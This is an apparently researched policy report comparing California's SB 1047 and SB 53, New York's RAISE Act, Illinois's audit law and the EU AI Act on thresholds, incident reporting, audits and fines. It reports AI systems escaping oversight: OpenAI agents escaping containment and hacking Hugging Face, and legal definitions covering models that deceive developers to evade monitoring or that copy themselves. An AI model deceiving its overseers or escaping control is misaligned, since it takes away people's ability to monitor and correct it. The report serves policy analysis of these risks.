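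From 2026 an independent auditor would have examined each developer every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. If a breach harmed someone or put the public in imminent danger, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for a later breach. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

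The bill set no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid "unreasonable risk", which resembles Britain's ALARP duty without the test of gross disproportion. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety protocol with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models. A careful developer could therefore have raised its rivals' compliance costs, which is less likely under ALARP.

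### The arguments over cost

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over its effect on innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill, as Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

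Supporters argued that the bill would add little to developers' costs. It would apply to a new model only if the developer had spent $100 million on computing, so each million dollars of testing and auditing would add less than one per cent to the computing cost. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of leading AI companies told Newsom in an open letter, quoted by the website California Compute, that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test for severe harms and add reasonable safeguards. If they were right, most of the expense would have fallen on developers who were not already taking these steps. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said that the large companies' commitments were admirable but unenforceable.

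Opponents were worried about a different harm. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with her own AI startup, argued that the bill would hurt American innovation. That worry was most plausible for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The bill's duty of care extended to copies that other people had altered, for example by removing the safeguards. A company cannot recall such copies, so it would have had to judge before release what strangers might do with them, and cautious lawyers might have advised against releasing the model at all. Universities and small firms that build on free models would then have lost access to them, even though the bill did not regulate those users.

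Supporters could answer that the bill was meant to prevent dangerous models without safeguards. But there was no agreed estimate of how likely a critical harm was, so neither side could weigh the models lost against the catastrophes avoided.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of actual risk. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large model.

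Newsom said less about cost than the bill's opponents had. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation, but he did not estimate what the bill would cost. Earlier that month he had been blunter, telling a conference run by the software company Salesforce that the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*.

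Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. It would be hard to address both complaints at low cost. A law that also covered small models would burden many more companies, including the startups that the $100 million test had exempted. A law about high-risk uses would shift much of the cost to hospitals, banks and other users, and would do little to stop deliberate misuse.

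Despite his veto, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be warranted. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and asked a group of researchers that included Li to help prepare it.

### The turn towards transparency

That group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. Li led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

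Bommasani and colleagues accepted Newsom's demand for evidence but defined evidence broadly. Besides harms that have already happened, they counted simulations, adversarial tests (in which researchers try to make a system misbehave) and the history of other technologies. A legislature could therefore act before a disaster. They also acknowledged that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm and that the science of testing AI is immature, so they favoured policies that would produce more evidence. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify": developers should disclose more about their safety practices and tests, employees who reveal dangers and outsiders who test models should have legal protection, and companies should report serious incidents after release.

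On cost, they recommended targeted measures that balance the technology's benefits against material risks, and similar rules across states so that developers would not have to comply with many different ones. They did not put a monetary value on either the benefits or the risks. Public opinion was divided in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that they cite, with 48 per cent worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent optimistic or excited.

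SB 1047 would have required developers, and eventually courts, to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable. The California Report's approach would first require developers to show the public and the state what they knew. Disclosure costs less than a ban on release, and the cost is easier to predict. If the information showed that the risk was small, legislators would have grounds to relax the rules. But disclosure prevents a catastrophe only if somebody reads the documents, finds the problem and can make the developer fix it.

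### What SB 53 requires

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and in July he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded it to follow the group's recommendations. Committee staff in the California Assembly described the result as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations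 and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold.

The statute treats a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could be killed or seriously hurt, or if property worth over $1 billion could be damaged or lost. Either is enough, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people would count even if it damaged no property. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. Summaries of the law differ on the threshold. Brookings, for example, gives it as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damages.

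Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would fall outside the definition. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 had also covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers that case only if it fits one of these three categories.

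California's legislators required only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and set no yearly frequency like the one Britain's regulator uses with its own limit of 50 deaths. California's casualty figure is still lower than those in xAI's and OpenAI's frameworks.

The legislators also limited an excuse that companies had written into their frameworks. A developer may ignore the risk from information that the public can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. A rival's careless model therefore does not take a risk outside the law. (SB 1047 was looser here, since information from a model too small for the bill would have counted as publicly available.)

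Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. It must describe, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

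When a frontier developer of any size releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. A model card with this information is enough, so a company that already publishes one has little extra to write. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

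Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model or loss of control over it that results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

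The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For a company just above the revenue test, that is less than one day's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A startup below the revenue test that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still report and disclose, but it faces no penalty under this clause if it fails to do so.

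### The duties that disappeared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties or, in most cases, $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
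| Release at an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No general prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the FLOP threshold | By regulation | By new legislation |

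SB 53 also dropped the executive's signed statement, the checks on cloud customers and a planned Board of Frontier Models. The loss of the audit matters most to the "verify" half of the California Report's formula, because the report listed third-party evaluation among the key instruments. Under SB 53, a developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but one that uses none can apparently comply by saying so.

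In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

SB 53 lets the Attorney General fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it also makes vague promises safer for them than exact ones, which discourages them from adding the measurable limits that SaferAI found missing from their frameworks.

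### Frontier models below the threshold

Legislators wanted to track the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. By December 2026, some of the most advanced models were below the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of those had advanced the frontier. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less", and reports that the figures include reinforcement learning. These models therefore remain below the threshold even under California's broad way of counting operations.

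SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, and the developer's safety framework does not have to cover it. If such a model causes an incident, the law encourages the developer to report it but does not require it. A company that has trained one model above the threshold has the full duties only for that model. Only the whistleblower rules apply more broadly, protecting safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, regardless of size.

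Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same LessWrong page, guesses that its Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations and that several of its Opus models used less. Nesov had earlier estimated that one generation of Opus used about 3 × 10²⁶. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the computation behind Claude. AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so an official who relied on public estimates could wrongly think the law covered a model.

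McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computation. If developers need a third as much computation each year for the same capability, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. At the assumed rate, the lower threshold would be as out of date by 2028 as the present one is now.

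A lower threshold need not burden small companies much, because the revenue test already exempts them from the heavier duties. A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have to publish some basic facts about it and report critical incidents. Most of the extra work would fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. SB 1047 would have been harder to fix, because its $100 million test would have exempted a model trained with 10²⁵ operations even if the state agency had lowered the FLOP threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, that training run costs about $14 million.

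The measure itself could also change. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Kaplan discusses limits that laboratories might adopt based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its main training. Loss tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, but it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

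California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can estimate in advance how many computing operations a model's training will use, but outsiders can't easily check the number unless companies publish it. Outsiders can run capability tests, but only once the model exists.

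### The law's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published in November 2026, examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It argues that a law that produces evidence is a sensible start, because legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law's clearest achievement so far is that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

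The law has made less visible progress in producing evidence. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce anonymised annual summaries until 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Their criticisms carry some extra weight because several of them helped design the approach. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report. Cuéllar, another co-author of the study, helped lead that report and has since joined Anthropic.

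SB 53 was tested when OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho, state officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener said Newsom should have kept the original bill. McCandlish says the law did not cover the incident because of its 10²⁶ threshold.

If McCandlish is right, SB 1047 would have missed the incident too, because it used the same FLOP threshold until 2027 and added a cost test. Wiener's argument is stronger on the definition of an incident. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 requires a report of an autonomous hack by a model above the threshold only if the hack injures someone, causes catastrophic harm or involves deception of the developer. Lowering the threshold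 alone might therefore not have made this incident reportable.

Newsom has since returned to several of the duties he vetoed. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September 2026 directing state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside AI companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two months later, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

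Other California laws prepare for outside audits without requiring them. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves auditors, and a court may take an audit into account if somebody sues the developer. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approval. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. A compulsory audit would probably need new legislation, and California's laws usually take effect in the January after they pass. Legislators can make a law take effect sooner by adding an urgency clause, but that requires a two-thirds vote.

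## Lower fines in New York and compulsory audits in Illinois

New York and Illinois have both adopted most of California's SB 53, including its definition of a catastrophe, but they impose different costs. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that made it much less strict. Illinois started from the milder text and added a yearly independent audit, which SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 does not.

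### From the June bill to the final law

New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year. Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, won back a few provisions, and Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

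| | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
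| Catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Same as New York from 2027 |
| Release at an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No general prohibition | No general prohibition |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

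Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, spends $1 billion on training and sells nothing. The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have imposed all of its duties on this laboratory. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not require it to publish a safety framework. The laboratory must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about any frontier model it releases, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

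Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, appears to be such a laboratory, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Route Fifty adds that Chinese AI companies generally have lower revenue, so the new test leaves out some of them too. (A laboratory inside a large Chinese technology group would still qualify, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies.)

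A revenue test works badly for AI laboratories funded mainly by investment, and revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. But the final law also covers some companies that the June bill would not have covered, such as one with $600 million of revenue and a training run that takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations but costs only $80 million.

The amendments also removed a rule about distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. At the computing prices assumed earlier for California, the $5 million test for distilled models would have covered training runs as small as about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-eighth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. It could therefore have covered some of the capable models that now fall below that threshold, if their developers had made them by distillation. But such a broad test would also have imposed unnecessary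 rules on fairly harmless models, which the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns is a problem with broad definitions in general.

New York broadened its definition of a catastrophe by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 and by counting cases where a model evades its developer's control. It also narrowed the definition by requiring that the harm come from a single incident and that a model acting alone commit a cyberattack or one of a few listed crimes, such as murder or theft. These changes don't affect compliance costs much, because a developer prepared for an attack that kills 100 people is mostly prepared for one that kills 51.

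The new definition of an incident matters more. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model, or a serious failure of its controls, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires a developer to report a theft only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe. New York's officials might therefore get no warning if a foreign government stole a frontier model but had not yet used it, and developers save little by not having to report such a theft.

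The June bill would also have required developers to have safeguards preventing an unreasonable risk of critical harm before releasing a model, and would have banned the release of any model that would create such a risk. The ban was potentially the most expensive part of the bill, since a developer that could not make a model safe enough would have lost the whole return on it. The final law requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk but sets no limit of its own on how much risk is acceptable.

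The lower fines weaken the remaining duties. A company with $10 billion of yearly revenue takes in about $1.1 million an hour, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than an hour's revenue. The June bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to comply, which could have stopped a release. Fines are the only remedy in the amended law, although the attorney general may have powers under other laws.

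One amendment raised costs for the large developers, who will pay for a new office to run the law. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Developers must also file a statement naming their main owners before they operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day if they don't. The office can write regulations and may consider further reporting requirements, but the agency that runs California's law has no similar power, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

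An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate included a yearly audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. Legislators took both out before passing the bill in June, although Cooley, a law firm, lists them among the things Hochul's amendments removed. Without that section, New York's law, unlike California's, has no special protection for AI employees who report dangers.

### Hochul's reasons and the sponsors' answer

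Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had a point, since the June bill required "appropriate safeguards" and forbade "unreasonable risk" without defining either. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

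Vagueness could explain why Hochul wanted to remove the ban on release. It might also explain the revenue test, since a company's revenue is easier to check than the market price of the computing it used. But it can't explain the lower fines, because a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million fine.

Industry groups had argued more directly about cost. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, asked for a veto, and the Chamber wrote that the bill lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare". The American Innovators Network, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. Transformer found that the network had also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. In some of the advertisements, the network warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of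 technology jobs in the state. That warning was exaggerated, because the bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent $100 million on training, though startups might have suffered if the ban had kept a model they wanted off the market.

Bores told Transformer that developers had failed to honour the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and had released models without publishing safety information. He wanted a legal minimum that would hold even when a company was chasing quarterly profits or trying to raise money. This argument also counts against the revenue test, because the final law mostly leaves out laboratories that depend on their next round of investment.

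After the deal, the sponsors emphasised what they had kept. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe only how they approach them. Bores told Route Fifty that this proved SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, which it remained for about six months.

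### What an Illinois auditor must check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, an earlier bill by SB 315's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, also covered chatbots and child protection. The enacted law keeps that bill's audits but limits safety to catastrophic risk, so far fewer companies bear its costs.

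The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring such experts.

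The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. It must explain any material departure and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It does not decide whether a model is safe. If a developer's framework commits it only to "consider" outside testing before a release, the developer passes if the auditor confirms that it considered such testing.

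The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Skipping the audit can cost it $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A bad report itself carries no penalty, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so an auditor's findings could lead the attorney general to bring a case.

### The case for audits and the objections

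Without an audit, the public has only the developer's word that it follows its published framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider move from self-reported compliance to verification. A company that has promised to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons may be tempted to skip some tests when a rival is about to release. Journalists can't see whether it did, but an auditor with access to internal records can, and knowing this may deter the company from skipping them.

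Audits can also appeal to people who distrust detailed regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In it, John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A compliance audit fits that view fairly well because legislators do not have to decide which tests developers should run.

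Developers are likely to object first to the price. The first compulsory audits are more than a year away, so there is no going rate. If an audit cost $3 million, it would take 0.6 per cent of revenue at a company just above the $500 million line and 0.03 per cent at one with $10 billion. That is modest beside the cost of training. An audit also covers the past year and does not delay a release, so the developer loses no sales by waiting. But a $3 million audit would cost three times the largest fine for a first failure to have one, so a company that cared only about money might skip it once.

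Confidentiality is a harder problem because auditors need to see unredacted documents, which may describe how a company protects its models from theft or which dangerous questions a model will answer. Each extra person who reads them could leak them. Illinois therefore lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the premises. These precautions are sensible, but they make the auditor's work difficult to check later. Even the state may see only part of the report, because a developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the attorney general's copy. The version of New York's bill that still included audits would have given state officials everything except what federal law required the company to withhold.

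There may also be too few auditors. Before Pritzker signed the bill, the trade blog Tech Jack Solutions noted that the audit industry the bill needs does not yet exist at scale. The delay until 2028 gives firms time to hire and train staff, but many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that need auditing. A small field also makes independence difficult. SaferAI, for example, scored a company's framework after helping that company write one. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even though this year's payment is safe.

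The law calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a settled meaning in financial accounting, where auditors have developed shared rules about evidence and sampling over decades. Frontier AI has no comparable rules, so two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the same company had complied.

### One definition of catastrophe, different costs

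The two states use the same casualty and damage figures and the same three kinds of dangerous conduct. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds all three state laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. The states therefore agree on which harms count, but not on what developers should spend to prevent them or how far to trust a company's account of its own precautions.

Pritzker said that without rules, a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported. But the two governors may differ less in principle than their laws suggest. When Hochul was negotiating over a ban on release and heavy fines, no state's frontier AI law had taken effect. By the time Illinois voted, large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so requiring audits of them was a smaller demand than imposing a new set of duties.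 Illinois also has no ban on release, and its maximum fines match New York's reduced ones.

Lawyers disagree about how much these differences will cost companies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common model. "Common model" seems more accurate for the main documents, since a developer can write one framework for all three states, including the extra detail New York requires. It can then file separate registrations and reports where required.

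Illinois has also tried to protect its audit requirement from a weaker federal rule. All three states let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. Congress could still override the state law. Unless that happens, officials in New York and California can read the published audit reports, even though their states don't require anyone to pay for the audits.

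## The European Union's broad definition and postponed deadlines

The American state laws on frontier AI cover only catastrophes. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers unfair recruitment software, surveillance and faulty AI in medical devices. In July 2026, legislators postponed many of the rules for these more ordinary uses, partly because of cost. A few days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine the developers of frontier models.

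### Why the Act protects rights as well as safety

In the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) that open the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), legislators promised a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. They listed rights separately instead of stretching the word "safety" to cover discrimination or surveillance, and they counted democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among those rights. The Act defines risk much as ISO/IEC does, but it also recognises psychological, societal and economic harms.

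The EU put all this in a single law partly for the sake of trade. It passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and legislators feared that companies would face different requirements in each country. The Act therefore stops member states from restricting AI on their own unless it explicitly lets them. If it had covered only physical safety, two countries could still have passed different laws on biased recruitment software. In this respect a broad definition can save companies money, because it replaces more national law.

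The other reason was constitutional, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds its institutions when they legislate. The Act's recitals say that AI should develop in accordance with the Charter. In practice, people also often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. A job applicant who does not know why the software rejected her will struggle to prove discrimination, even where it is already illegal.

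The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts CVs, marks exams, scores borrowers or assists in surgery. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for models with "systemic risk".

### Systemic risk without a casualty threshold

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

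*Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risks. Some would be familiar in California, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and models that copy themselves. It also lists risks that would be unfamiliar there, including harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A model that misled millions of voters could therefore pose a systemic risk even if it injured nobody.

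In practice the definition is narrower. Most frontier developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help them comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists four risks that every developer following the Code's safety chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to rights, but has more discretion in identifying them. It will probably spend most of its testing budget on manipulation and the dangers that California also covers.

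### An incident that only the EU would count

Suppose employers in several EU countries screen job applicants with software built on a frontier model, and the software systematically rejects people of one ethnic group. This would not count towards California's threshold for a catastrophe, because it injures nobody and damages no property. But the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and those laws forbid ethnic discrimination in employment.

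Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) would count a breach of rights only if it interfered with them significantly and on a large scale, so a single unlawful rejection might not qualify. But the guidance is about high-risk systems and explicitly excludes the incidents that frontier developers must report.

The Act tells frontier developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into deadlines. These produce very different results from California's SB 53:

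| Event | EU, under the Code | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software built on a frontier model rejects an ethnic group | Report within 15 days | No report |
| A patient dies after a model gives wrong medical advice | Report within 10 days | No report |
| Hackers steal a model but have not yet used it | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, without causing harm so far | No clear deadline | Report within 15 days, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk |

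The last row shows that the EU's definition is narrower than California's in one respect. It mostly covers harm that has already happened, while California's also covers one kind of warning sign. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to update their risk reports to the Commission after a serious near miss.

### The duties above 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate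 a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so its duties may apply to the recent Claude models that California's duties don't cover. The EU also has no revenue test, so a startup with no sales that releases a model this large has the same basic duties as Google. However, the Code lets small companies write less detailed reports.

Article 55 of the Act sets out the main duties for developers of these models. They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The duties of all developers of general-purpose models apply to them too, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy.

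The article is about a page long and does not specify how much testing is enough. The Code's safety and security chapter is meant to do that.

### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

A developer that follows the Code must first write and justify criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria must include measurable tiers, based for example on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above any that the developer's models have reached. The developer then works out which tier the new model belongs to, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together.

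The margin allows for weaknesses in the tests. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards if it enables half of a group of novices to complete a difficult step in growing a virus. In the company's trial, 40 per cent of the novices succeed, but the company thinks better prompting could add another 15 percentage points. Adding that margin brings the figure to 55 per cent, so the company has to treat the model as over the limit.

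If a risk is unacceptable, or may soon become so, the developer must restrict the model, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. The developer can't go ahead merely because the remedy is expensive, but it can consider the expense when it writes the criteria for acceptable risk, since the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster or number of deaths. Khlaaf and West's objection that companies decide how much risk the public must bear therefore applies in Europe too.

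The EU adds a regulator that sees the company's reasoning. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the developer's full safety framework and a report on each model. The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must also include five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The developer must usually update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

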